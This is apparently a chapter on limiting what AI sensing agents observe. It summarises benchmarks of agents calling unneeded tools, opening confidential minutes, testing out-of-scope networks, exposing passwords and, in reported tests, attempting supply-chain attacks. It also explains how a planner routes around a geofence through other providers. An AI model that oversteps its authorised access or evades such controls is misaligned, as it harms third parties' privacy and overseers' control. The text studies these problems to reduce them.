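The test can identify useless observations, but it doesn't measure how valuable the others are. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that no test using the diagram alone can do better for a single decision, because whenever this one finds a route, some set of probabilities and pay-offs makes the observation valuable. The paper also shows how a harmless-looking observation can carry sensitive information. In its example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so the program gains nothing from observing it. Knowing an applicant's school improves the prediction, but race influences which school people attend, so a program that uses the school also responds to race. It stops doing so if the school is removed from its inputs.

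The test rules out little in the insurer's case, because the same wind hit every tree, fence and shed in the neighbourhood. It may exclude a neighbour's tax return, which has no obvious connection to the roof, but not her photographs of the storm. The diagram also depends on the goal. If the insurer also asks the agent to set premiums, a trampoline that had no bearing on storm damage becomes worth observing.

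### When an agent calls one more tool

Agents that run on language models do not normally perform these calculations before each tool call. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, proposed a simpler account of how they choose. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the task needs a certain tool. Leaving out a needed tool costs c⁻, and calling an unneeded one costs c⁺. The agent should call the tool when the expected cost of leaving it out is greater:

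θ × c⁻ > (1 − θ) × c⁺.

If r is the ratio c⁻/c⁺, this rearranges to

θ > 1/(1 + r).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent should call a tool only if the task is more likely than not to need it. When leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad, a probability above 10 per cent is enough. The same formula applies to the surveyor decision. Failing to visit a damaged roof wastes $800, the $1,000 loss minus the $200 cost of a visit. Visiting a sound roof wastes $200, so the ratio is 4 and the threshold is 20 per cent. An agent that treats an incomplete answer as a serious failure and unnecessary access as nearly harmless will have a very low threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues offer this as a way to interpret agents' behaviour and do not claim to have found such a calculation inside the models.

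To measure the behaviour, the researchers wrote 240 requests in eight areas: banking, healthcare, shopping, email and calendars, human resources, smart homes, travel and social media. Each area had six tools, and two annotators identified the smallest set that would satisfy the literal words of each request. The researchers then reworded the requests to reach 720 short tasks. They gave these to seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families and divided the number of tools each model called by the number the task needed. A ratio of 1 means that the model called the right number of tools, though not necessarily the right ones.

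All seven models called too many tools on average. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the average excess was about 0.7 calls per task. DeepSeek-v3 called only 80 per cent of the tools it needed, compared with 90 to 98 per cent for the others, so its low ratio does not indicate careful selection. Changing how randomly the models chose words had no measurable effect. Different models also tended to choose the same unnecessary tools, usually ones closely related to the request, so an operator can't rely on a second model to identify the first one's unnecessary calls.

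The wording of the request mattered most. Each task came in a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all requiring the same minimum set of tools. Models made almost no unnecessary tool calls when requests were precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as they needed when requests were vague. For example, when a user asked for "an update on my finances", the benchmark allowed only the current account balance, but one agent also retrieved the savings balance, transactions, bank cards and the account holder's details.

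A model's excess also depends on how many related tools it has. When the researchers added tools from other areas, the ratio levelled off at about 2 once there were 24. When they gave two models more tools from the same area and used only moderate and vague requests, the ratio was 3.60 with ten tools and about 4.2 with 15 or 20. A sensing agent is closer to the second case because its satellite archive, drone and scraper can all provide evidence about the same roof.

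Literal wording is a strict standard because users may want more than they ask for. The researchers had people judge 340 of the excess calls as if they had made the requests themselves. The raters considered 71 per cent unwanted, 17 per cent neutral and 12 per cent wanted. For vague requests, the unwanted share fell to 64 per cent. The raters stood in for users whose own data the tools retrieved. A third party, such as a neighbour whose garden an agent observes for an insurer, might judge an extra call differently.

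### Asking for reasons and removing calls

Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tried to reduce the excess with instructions. Telling the models to access only the minimum data necessary lowered the average ratio from 1.72 to 1.18, but the share of needed tools they called fell from about 93 to 86 per cent. Telling them to restate the user's request before acting made no useful difference. An exact list of permitted tools worked best, reducing the ratio to 0.96 while preserving the needed calls. But someone had to know the right tools in advance, and when the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number.

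The researchers' own method, SelfAudit, needs no such list. The agent writes down the tools it plans to call and why, identifies the words in the request that justify each one, drops any tool it can't justify and makes the remaining calls. In tests on moderate and vague requests with four models that had high excess, SelfAudit reduced privacy excess, the number of categories of personal information that unnecessary calls retrieved, by 43 per cent. The ratio of tools fell from 2.28 to 1.68, and the share of needed tools that the agents called fell from 94 to 89 per cent.

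Most of the improvement came from the removal step. When the models only had to justify their calls, privacy excess rose by 9 per cent. When they removed calls without writing justifications, it fell by 36 per cent. Asking an agent for reasons will therefore not necessarily make it observe less if it can find a reason for every observation. The full method also works less well when the request is vague. Asked "What's the latest on my social media?", one agent kept four of its five planned calls, arguing that "latest" could include messages and new followers. An agent could interpret a request for "everything relevant to the storm" in a similarly broad way.

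SelfAudit also treats all categories of personal information alike. In one smart-home task, a user asked what was happening at home, and an agent without SelfAudit called five tools. With SelfAudit, the agent called only the camera tool. The benchmark gave this a perfect score, although people in the house might have preferred the agent to check the energy meter instead.

### Tasks with a tempting shortcut

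*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when unnecessary access looks especially useful. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 simulated tasks in seven areas, including finance, security, cloud computing and research. Each task has a permitted way to finish and several shortcuts that exceed the agent's authority, such as reading data or using a tool without permission, widening the task, or working for longer than it should. A run counts as "drift", the benchmark's term for overreach, if the agent takes at least one of these shortcuts.

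In one example, a user asked for a summary of a financial report for the marketing team. One model read the report, wrote the summary and sent it, as permitted. Another noticed a reference to a coming board meeting, opened the confidential minutes and added the next quarter's budget plans to the summary. The reference contained no instruction to open the minutes and only made them look relevant, just as a satellite picture of fallen branches might make a neighbour's garden look relevant.

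Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks and drifted in 43 to 61 per cent of their runs. The most common drift was collecting too much data, usually early to midway through a run. Widening the task and continuing for too long tended to come later. For a sensing agent, this suggests checking the first searches as well as the final report.

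Most of the tasks could be completed without drift. Eight models each attempted every task up to four times, and on 86 per cent of the tasks at least one run succeeded without drift. On another 8 per cent no run succeeded, and on 5 per cent every successful run involved drift. But on an average task, only about a third of the runs succeeded without drift.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents drift in ordinary use, because the benchmark's construction favoured tasks in which models take shortcuts. The researchers ran two models four times each on every task, and a task passed the automatic check only if at least two of the eight runs took a shortcut. They revised tasks that failed and sent the remaining failures for human review. Some of the permitted paths may also be flawed, since a person who examined 20 tasks found the path fully workable in only 14. The benchmark is good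 evidence that capable models take unnecessary access when it looks helpful, but weak evidence of how often such opportunities arise.

Making an agent plan separately from acting reduced drift from 61 to 8 per cent of runs with one Qwen model. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent, so an operator could mistake an agent that gets little done for one that respects its limits.

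### Whether better agents overreach more

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents acquire rather than what they later disclose. Its 1,182 cases use simulated records in 16 areas, and each can be completed with narrow access to those records. An agent overreaches if, for instance, it loads a patient's full history when the user asked about today, or retrieves a list of purchases that reveals a pregnancy. The cases leave out explicit pressure and deceptive cues, so they are a better guide than the drift benchmark to how agents behave when they aren't tempted to overreach.

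Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. They tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2 per cent of the runs. Many of these acts went beyond observation, such as deleting emails or posting to a forum, so the figure does not measure how often agents observed too much.

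The three benchmarks disagree about whether more capable models overreach more:

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks completed, by model | Runs with overreach, by model | Link between completion and overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | 10 | 54–86% | 7–52% | Strong (rank correlation 0.82) |
| Cao and colleagues | 13 | 27–93% | 3–61% | Strong (correlation 0.86) |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 4 | 83–95% | 15–24% | None across 24 combinations |

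Part of the link between capability and drift in the first two benchmarks comes from models too weak to complete most tasks. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3 per cent of Cao and colleagues' runs, but it completed only 27 per cent of the tasks. An agent that has trouble reaching any database will rarely reach one it doesn't need. When Cao and colleagues compared individual runs and controlled for model family and type of task, successful runs were not significantly more likely than failed ones to involve drift.

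Overreach varied widely among the stronger models. In the privacy cases, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86 per cent of the tasks, but GPT-5.1 acquired unnecessary data in 21 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52 per cent. In the drift benchmark, the largest Qwen model drifted in 43 per cent of runs and a much smaller one in 61 per cent, though their success rates were almost equal. Capability gives an agent more opportunities to observe too much, but developers can evidently build models of similar ability that do so less often.

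The benchmark that found no link had little chance of finding one, since three of its four models completed about 95 per cent of the tasks. Its weakest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, often failed at high reasoning effort because it kept exploring until it reached the step limit. In one case, the user asked it to find a sales target in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there, but did not finish the task. A less successful agent can therefore observe more, because it keeps looking after a better one would have stopped. Clouds over the 40 roofs could have a similar effect, since each unusable picture gives the agent a reason to try another source.

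More reasoning barely changed the average rate of unauthorised acts, which was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task acted without authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent when agents did not ask. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, software, effort and area of work, but they did not assign agents at random to ask, so asking may not have caused it. The simulated user also always answered and refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy claims manager might approve whatever the agent suggests.

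### Agents that leave an explicit scope

Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that stating the limits clearly can greatly reduce unauthorised actions. They gave programming agents harmless tasks in two versions, one of which stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code did nothing unauthorised with the statement, but the rate rose to 17.1 per cent without it. Qu and colleagues infer that the agents were following the wording of the statement and not working out the boundary from the task. *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.5 per cent of harmless programming tasks. In one of them, four agents were asked only to move a database to a new layout, and all four exposed live passwords or keys.

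The design of the software around the model also seems to affect how often agents take unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes Qu and colleagues' benchmark, which covered about 7,500 runs across four products. The three products that let agents proceed freely had much higher rates of such actions than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

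A clear statement worked less well in a longer, more open-ended task. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. This work is more like sensing than most office tasks are, because testers scan a network to find out what is there, and each discovery suggests where to look next. Forty testers each worked for eight hours on identical copies of a simulated network. Half could use an AI agent, and all had the same authorised targets.

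Of the 20 testers with AI, 15 went outside the scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the other group made 8. Four people made 87 per cent of the AI group's out-of-scope attempts, but overreach remained much more common in that group after the researchers excluded those four and their matched partners. The AI group also did better work, finding an average of 15.3 valid weaknesses each, compared with 5.6 in the other group.

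At the start, the testers had told the agents which targets were in scope. In one case, the agent was checking connections to two authorised parts of the network when it discovered a third and tested it without further instruction. In another, the agent proposed an out-of-scope network as a possible next step and the tester selected it. The agent treated the selection as permission and continued even after recognising that the network was not on the original list. An insurer's employee could widen a search in the same way by accepting an agent's suggestion to "check the surrounding properties".

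The study tested one AI system, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in one test network, so other systems may stay within limits better. It also measured people and agents together, although the same system working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts. Still, it shows that stating the scope at the outset can fail to keep a long task within it, even with a person supervising. Yu and colleagues recommend using software to check each tool call against the authorised targets.

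### Results on newer models

Some models newer than those in most of these benchmarks appear to behave better. OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task, drawing on an earlier incident that involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

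This is a large improvement on a relevant problem, since a roof hidden by cloud can also make a task impossible. But it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra stays within scope elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, includes less favourable results from outside evaluators. In their simulations, the model tried to insert malicious code through the maintainers of shared software and created fake identities.

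Rates of overreach also vary widely between tests of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 48 per cent of OpenAI's trials but in only 14 to 19 per cent of the runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, depending on the agent software. Newer models do not always overreach less. According to NeuralTrust, another security company, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in programming tasks.

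Overreach has also affected real systems. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and linked them to tests of the models' hacking ability. It found three by having AI agents search about 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only when it examined those runs later. The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something. Still, the incidents suggest that an operator with a complete log may fail to notice an observation that its agent should not have made.

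### From office records to cameras and satellites

None of these studies gave an agent control of a real camera network, drone or satellite. The closest test was the smart-home part of Zhang, Wan and colleagues' benchmark, where one tool returned the status of security cameras and recent events. Agents there called 2.37 tools for each one needed, the highest ratio of the eight areas. The researchers observed that the excess tended to be higher where many tools concerned the same thing, such as a single home. They did not show that the models were especially likely to use cameras.

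Sensing differs from office work in ways that could reduce overreach. New satellite pictures and drone flights cost money and take time, while most of the benchmark tools were free and immediate. SkyFi's agent must also get the customer's approval before it spends anything. As in the surveyor example, a price eliminates the least valuable observations. It has less effect on stored pictures, web pages and cameras the operator already owns, and excessive observation would probably be most common with these.

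Other differences could make each excess observation more harmful. In the privacy benchmark, an agent could always make a narrow request, such as for two laboratory results instead of a full medical record. A satellite customer may not be able to, because the smallest order can include thousands of properties. Counting tool calls would then miss most of the excess, and an agent that bought one large picture would score better than one that bought two small ones.

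It is also harder to say what a sensing task authorises. "Check my balance" specifies a single piece of information, but "Assess the storm damage" specifies neither a source nor a level of certainty, and vague requests like this produced the most excess. A literal reading might permit too little for a fair assessment, while a generous one could include the neighbour's garden. Asking the insurer would settle only part of the question, because the neighbour has given it no authority over her privacy.

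Researchers could build a direct test fairly easily from stored pictures. They could give an agent the 40 addresses, ensure that a clear picture of each roof was available, and record how much land outside the insured plots it asked to see and how often it kept looking after it had enough evidence. They could vary the wording, the price of each picture and the amount of cloud. Comparing the agent with human assessors who had the same tools would show how much of the excess comes from the agent and how much from the task.

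## Limits on place, time and image detail

An insurer can protect the neighbours by using a geofence to put their land out of bounds, without judging why its agent would observe them. A geofence is a boundary on a map that software checks before a device may move, record or deliver an image. It is often combined with a time window and a limit on image detail. In the planning model, the geofence removes some observations from the actions the agent can choose.

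### How software checks a geofence

Suppose an agent requests a picture that covers an area Q, dates from time t and has pixels d metres wide. An exclusion fence consists of a polygon P, a time window W, a smallest permitted pixel size d₀ and a response. The response applies when

Q ∩ P ≠ ∅, t ∈ W and d < d₀.

An exclusion fence forbids a picture if it overlaps the protected area, was taken during the protected period and is sharper than the fence allows. An inclusion fence permits a picture only if its footprint Q lies entirely inside the permitted area P, its date t falls within the permitted period W and its pixel size d is at least the minimum d₀. For example, an inclusion fence limits the insurer's agent to 40 roofs, the month after the storm and pixels of 50 centimetres or larger.

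To find out whether a drone is inside a polygon, a program draws a line outward from the drone's position and counts how many times the line crosses the polygon's edge. An odd number means the drone is inside. For a picture, the program calculates where two polygons overlap. Anyone with the same coordinates can repeat either calculation and get the same answer.

The coordinates are less reliable. If a roof's position on the map could be wrong by 5 metres, the insurer has to widen the polygon by 5 metres on every side to be sure of including the whole roof. A square roof of 200 square metres is about 14 metres across. The widened polygon is about 24 metres across and covers about 580 square metres, so about two-thirds of the permitted area isn't roof. On a narrow plot, some of that extra area belongs to the neighbours.

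Satellite pictures always cover more than the 40 roofs, so the provider has to crop them to fit an inclusion fence. The satellite still records all 25 square kilometres of the minimum order, but the provider delivers only the parts inside the polygons. Refusing any picture that extends beyond the roofs would be simpler, but it would leave the insurer with nothing.

Blurring replaces groups of pixels with their average. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 50 pixels when each pixel is 40 centimetres wide, but only about two when each is 2 metres wide. A viewer could still see that a neighbour has a large garden, but not what she keeps in it.

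Delaying access to images protects things that move. Suppose a picture of a parked missile launcher loses half its value to an attacker every 12 hours, because the launcher may have left. After four days the picture has 1/256 of its original value, while a picture of a runway has lost almost none. Similarly, a two-week delay would stop a burglar from using a picture of an empty driveway but would not hide a swimming pool from a tax inspector.

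### Where a drone is and what it sees

A fence around a drone's position can leave its camera free to look anywhere. Imagine that the insurer's drone hovers 30 metres above a policyholder's land, 10 metres from the neighbour's boundary. If a line of sight points downward at an angle θ below the horizontal, it meets level ground at a distance of

x = h / tan θ,

where h is the drone's height. A camera that points straight down with a 60-degree field of view has its outer lines of sight at 60 degrees below the horizontal, so it sees 17 metres in each direction, including 7 metres of the neighbour's land. If the pilot tilts the camera until the top of the picture is 10 degrees below the horizontal, it sees 170 metres, or 160 metres beyond the boundary. The drone hasn't moved, and a fence that checks only its position would allow both pictures.

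A fence on what the drone sees has to calculate the picture's footprint, the area of ground it covers, from the drone's height, the lens, the camera angle and the shape of the land. The picture can also show tall objects that stand closer to the drone than the footprint does. If a drone is 30 metres up and the bottom of its picture is 20 degrees below the horizontal, the visible ground begins 82 metres away, but the picture can include an upstairs window 70 metres away and 5 metres above the ground. The program should therefore check everything between the drone and the far edge of the footprint. A picture that includes the horizon has no far edge, so the program would have to refuse it or mask the upper part.

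In *Drones/UAVs and remote sensing*, a chapter of guidance for humanitarian organisations, Marelli (2024) notes that altitude and camera angle strongly affect whether a picture identifies anyone. He suggests increasing either, or blurring people automatically. However, if a drone doubles its altitude to 60 metres, a camera pointing straight down records half as much detail but covers four times as much ground, so more neighbours appear, each less clearly.

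Restrictions on satellite pictures apply to the footprint, which is the area of ground a picture covers. Restricting the satellite's own position would make little sense, because satellites cross every country as they orbit.

### Who can lift a geofence

How firmly a geofence holds depends on where the check happens and who controls it.

| Where the check happens | What it can prevent | Who can lift it |
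|---|---|---|
| The drone's software | Take-off, crossing a boundary or recording | The manufacturer, the pilot if the app allows it, or anyone able to alter the software |
| The provider's ordering system | A new picture, or a sale from the archive | The provider, for everyone or for chosen customers |
| Delivery of the picture | A customer's access to a picture that exists | The provider, at any later date |
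| Software that screens the agent's tool calls | Any request for a place outside the scope | The operator |

A manufacturer can easily remove the limits it sets on where its drones fly. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, began building no-fly zones around airports into its software in 2013. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI added central Washington. Later that year it announced a system that updated the zones and let users with verified accounts unlock some of them. The zones were mainly meant to protect aircraft and sensitive sites, and they did not restrict what a drone's camera could record.

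In January 2025 DJI announced that its American apps would replace the no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot could dismiss. It had made a similar change in much of Europe the year before. DJI argued that pilots are ultimately responsible for their flights, and that authorities could now find offenders more easily because drones broadcast their identity and position. DJI was free to make the change because no law had required it to build the no-fly zones into its apps.

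Both American and European rules place the main duty on the person flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration restricts where people may fly drones and requires most drones to broadcast their position, but it does not generally require software that stops a drone at a boundary. The broadcast does not include the direction of the camera, so it wouldn't show that a drone was filming sideways into a neighbour's garden. European Union rules allow member states to create drone zones for privacy as well as safety. Several classes of drone must carry a "geo-awareness" function, which loads the zones and warns the pilot of a possible breach. If an agent is flying, it can weigh the warning against other information and continue, unless the operator has programmed the drone to stop.

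### American satellite licences

Governments have more formal power over satellites. Every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration since 1992 (*Blind Spots*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). A provision in these licences, known as shutter control, lets the government order a company to withhold pictures for national security reasons. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a publisher, it is largely protected from First Amendment challenges.

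As of May 2026, the government had never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2020 the government updated the rules, narrowing its powers and recognising that foreign satellites could often supply similar pictures. It also promised to apply restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

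American law has restricted detail as well as place. For many years, US companies could sell pictures of Israel only if each pixel covered a patch of ground at least 2 metres wide. The government later reduced the limit to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 pixels to cover the ground that one covered before. It did so because foreign companies were already selling sharper pictures, according to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack (2026). By then, the old limit no longer kept such pictures off the market and only helped foreign companies compete with American ones.

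### The withheld pictures of the Middle East

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf. On 6 March Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land each day, began to hold back new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days. Customers can usually get its high-resolution pictures within a few hours, according to AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Within a week Planet had lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases.

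On 4 April, Planet Labs told customers that it would withhold pictures dating back to 9 March and expected to do so until the conflict ended. It would make exceptions case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). The restrictions also covered pictures that were already available. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, citing *The Economist*, describes a researcher who looked for pictures of the Iranian coast on 6 March and found that ones available the day before had gone.

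In an email of 4 April, which it gave to the Columbia Journalism Review, Planet said that the US government had asked all providers to withhold pictures "voluntarily". Planet had described the earlier delays as its own decision after talks with experts inside and outside government. However, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had asked Planet in March to restrict new pictures, according to *Több mint ötven iráni katonai objektumot ért találat a konfliktus kezdete óta* (Ancsy, 2026). The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on intelligence matters.

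Vantor, the other large American provider, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with a request to all providers. Vantor had for years reserved the right to limit who could order new pictures or buy old ones during a conflict, and it had imposed such limits for parts of the Middle East. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes Vantor's statement that no government, military organisation or third party had mandated these decisions.

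Neither company cited a legal order. A voluntary request has advantages for a government because the 2020 promise about the smallest area and shortest period applies to formal restrictions, and a request leaves no order to challenge. Companies still have reason to comply. Defence and intelligence customers, including foreign governments, provided $94.2 million of the roughly $127 million in revenue that Planet reported in June, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). Some operators earn up to 59 per cent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence, according to Рудич's *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation.

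The restrictions depended partly on who the customer was, as well as on place and time. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors in June that "all our core customers continue to have access in that area, straight away." He said the hold was really about publication, and that Planet supplied the media as needed where this caused no security problem.

### From the July release to the December reports

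Planet's satellites had kept photographing the region, so the company could reverse its decision. In July it restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). BBC journalists used them to examine the damage around Esfahan and Bushehr, two areas with nuclear sites. If the government had stopped the satellites from taking pictures, these pictures would not exist.

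Some restrictions remained. In *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, the image reseller Apollo Mapping reported on 6 October that there were "no-go security zones" where it had been unable to deliver high-resolution pictures or detailed elevation models during the previous six months. It said that the zones included places in Europe and North America and had recently shrunk a great deal. The company invited customers to email their area of interest and a description of their project, so a person would once again read the purpose of at least these orders.

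News outlets reported the restrictions again in late November and early December, but did not describe a new government request. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) both drew on the *New York Times*, which had published an opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs on 11 November. Ballinger and Toombs wrote that the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. By then, Planet had restored part of its service. In a new development, the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

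### Security and scrutiny

The case for the restrictions is that a recent picture can help an enemy choose a target. Planet said it wanted to keep its pictures from being "tactically leveraged by adversarial actors" against allied troops and civilians. An Iranian drone had killed six American service members at a port in Kuwait in the first days of the war. A provider that sells to thousands of customers can't easily tell which of them will pass a picture on, so withholding it from most of them is safer than trying to identify the dangerous ones.

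It is less clear that Iran relied on American pictures. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used any US company's pictures. Iran had its own sources, and several outlets reported that it received targeting data from Russia and pictures from China. In May, the US government placed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite pictures to Iran. Militarnyi reports that, according to Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, when American companies stopped supplying pictures of certain places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered their own.

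Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that pictures should be kept from being used for targeting but thought a two-week delay was enough. He suspected the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. His argument is strong for troops and vehicles, which move, but weaker for buildings, because even weeks later an attacker may be able to tell from a picture of a damaged radar station whether to strike it again. But Iran published its own pictures of more than a hundred strikes, so it evidently knew what it had hit in many cases.

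Journalists and researchers objected that they had lost a way to check government claims. Early in the war, Planet's images had helped show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an elementary school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, argued that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute. Even the original four-day delay would have held images back until after that period. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists other work that the restrictions hindered, including monitoring Iran's nuclear programme and assessing the needs of refugees.

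The short delay is better justified because it does the most to protect targets that move, and everyone eventually gets the evidence. The indefinite hold concealed more evidence while providing less protection. Neither the government nor Planet has published evidence that the hold prevented an attack, though such evidence might be secret.

### How a planner gets around a geofence

Reporters who lost Planet's pictures looked for other sources, much as a planning agent would look for another route when an action is blocked. Some turned to Airbus, the European aerospace company, which sold single pictures for a few hundred dollars. Resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offered others. Bellingcat mapped damage using radar data from a European public satellite. The *Washington Post* compared Iran's pictures with older ones from Planet and blurrier ones from Europe's Copernicus satellites,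 and identified damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, including ten structures that did not appear in Iran's pictures.

Others observed the surroundings instead of the target. Chris Osieck and his colleagues investigated air strikes on oil depots in Tehran by using weather satellites to model smoke plumes and wind, then combining the results with social media footage. People made all these substitutions, often over days or weeks, but an agent with access to several catalogues could make many of the same searches in minutes.

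An agent can get around a geofence without intending to. When a provider refuses a picture, a planner that maximises the value of its assessment moves to the next best source, just as it would if the picture were cloudy. A geofence at a single provider therefore works like a price increase. In the earlier storm example, an imperfect picture was worth $79 a roof, or $3,160 for all 40. If a provider that charges $200 refuses to sell the picture and another offers it for $300, the agent still gains by buying it, so the refusal adds $100 to the agent's costs without protecting anyone.

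Suppose n providers can photograph the same neighbourhood, and provider i refuses pictures of the area Pᵢ. The area that is closed to the agent is

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ,

because a place remains hidden only if every provider refuses it. Adding another provider can shrink this area but never enlarge it. A marketplace such as SkyFi could cover many providers at once by applying one fence to its whole catalogue. The fence would still not cover the insurer's own drone.

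Older pictures and other viewpoints create further gaps. If a fence covers only the month after the storm, the agent can still use last year's picture of the neighbour's garden, and the pool it shows is probably still there. A fence that blocks the view from above still lets the drone photograph the garden sideways from the policyholder's land, unless the drone's software checks the footprint. The agent might also infer the wind's strength from trees in a public park, which is better for the neighbour because the agent doesn't see the garden at all.

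Providers could close some of the gaps by sharing a list of protected places, but the list would be sensitive. Ballinger mapped the areas where American companies had stopped releasing pictures, and any adversary could do the same. The investigation Рудич summarised found pictures missing for places including Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti and Crete. This may matter little for military bases, since most are well known. A shared list of women's refuges would be far more dangerous, because it would reveal addresses that residents need to keep secret.

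For ordinary commercial work, the fence is better placed around the agent. The insurer's software can apply one set of polygons to every tool call, whether to a satellite catalogue or a drone. Adding a provider then gives the agent no new access to the neighbours' land. This works only if the agent has no other route to the providers and each tool accepts or returns coordinates. The software can also tell the agent that the insurer has excluded the land, instead of returning an error that looks like a technical fault. Qu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to help, but the penetration testers' agents left a stated scope anyway, so the software should block the call as well as explain why.

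The insurer can remove this fence at any time, so the fence protects the neighbours from the agent but not from the insurer. Protecting them from the insurer requires a check that someone else controls, such as the provider or a regulator, and that brings back the problem of switching.

### What coordinates cannot express

A geofence is easier to enforce than a rule about purpose because it does not depend on anyone's motives. An auditor with the fence's polygons and a log of image footprints can recalculate every decision without estimating what the agent expected to learn. A more capable agent may find better reasons to observe a neighboring property, but those reasons don't affect the result. The insurer can also test the fence before using it by sending a thousand requests close to the boundary and counting the mistakes.

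These limits apply whatever the reason for looking, so they let a search for trampolines through but can also be too strict. During the restrictions on imagery of the Middle East, an insurer assessing storm damage in Dubai could have been refused, just like someone choosing a target. An exclusion around the neighbour's garden would stop a rescue team from looking there for her missing child, unless someone had written an exception and someone else could check that the emergency was real.

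Geofences also protect land better than they protect people. The neighbour is covered while she sits in her geofenced garden but not when she visits a policyholder across the road. Moving the geofence with her would require tracking her at all times, which is more surveillance than the insurer's agent was likely to carry out. And if she posts a holiday photograph on a public web page, it may have no coordinates for the agent to check against a geofence.

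## Limits on what a scraper may collect

Every web page has an address, and website owners use these addresses to tell scrapers which pages they may visit. Like a browser, a scraper requests a page from a web server and receives the page's code. It then extracts the text, pictures and links, and may follow the links to more pages. A crawler is a scraper that follows links across many sites, usually to build a search index or collect training data.

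A scraper is a sensing tool because it observes people through what they and others post about them. It collects pictures that someone else has already taken, perhaps years ago, so cloud and garden fences don't block the insurer's view. A claimant's holiday post can show where she was, for how long and with whom, even if her companions have never posted anything themselves. Neither she nor her companions can tell that an agent has read the page.

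### Reading a robots.txt file

Website owners state their limits in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on each site. Its format became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. Suppose a roofer's site has this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /customers/
Allow: /customers/reviews/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

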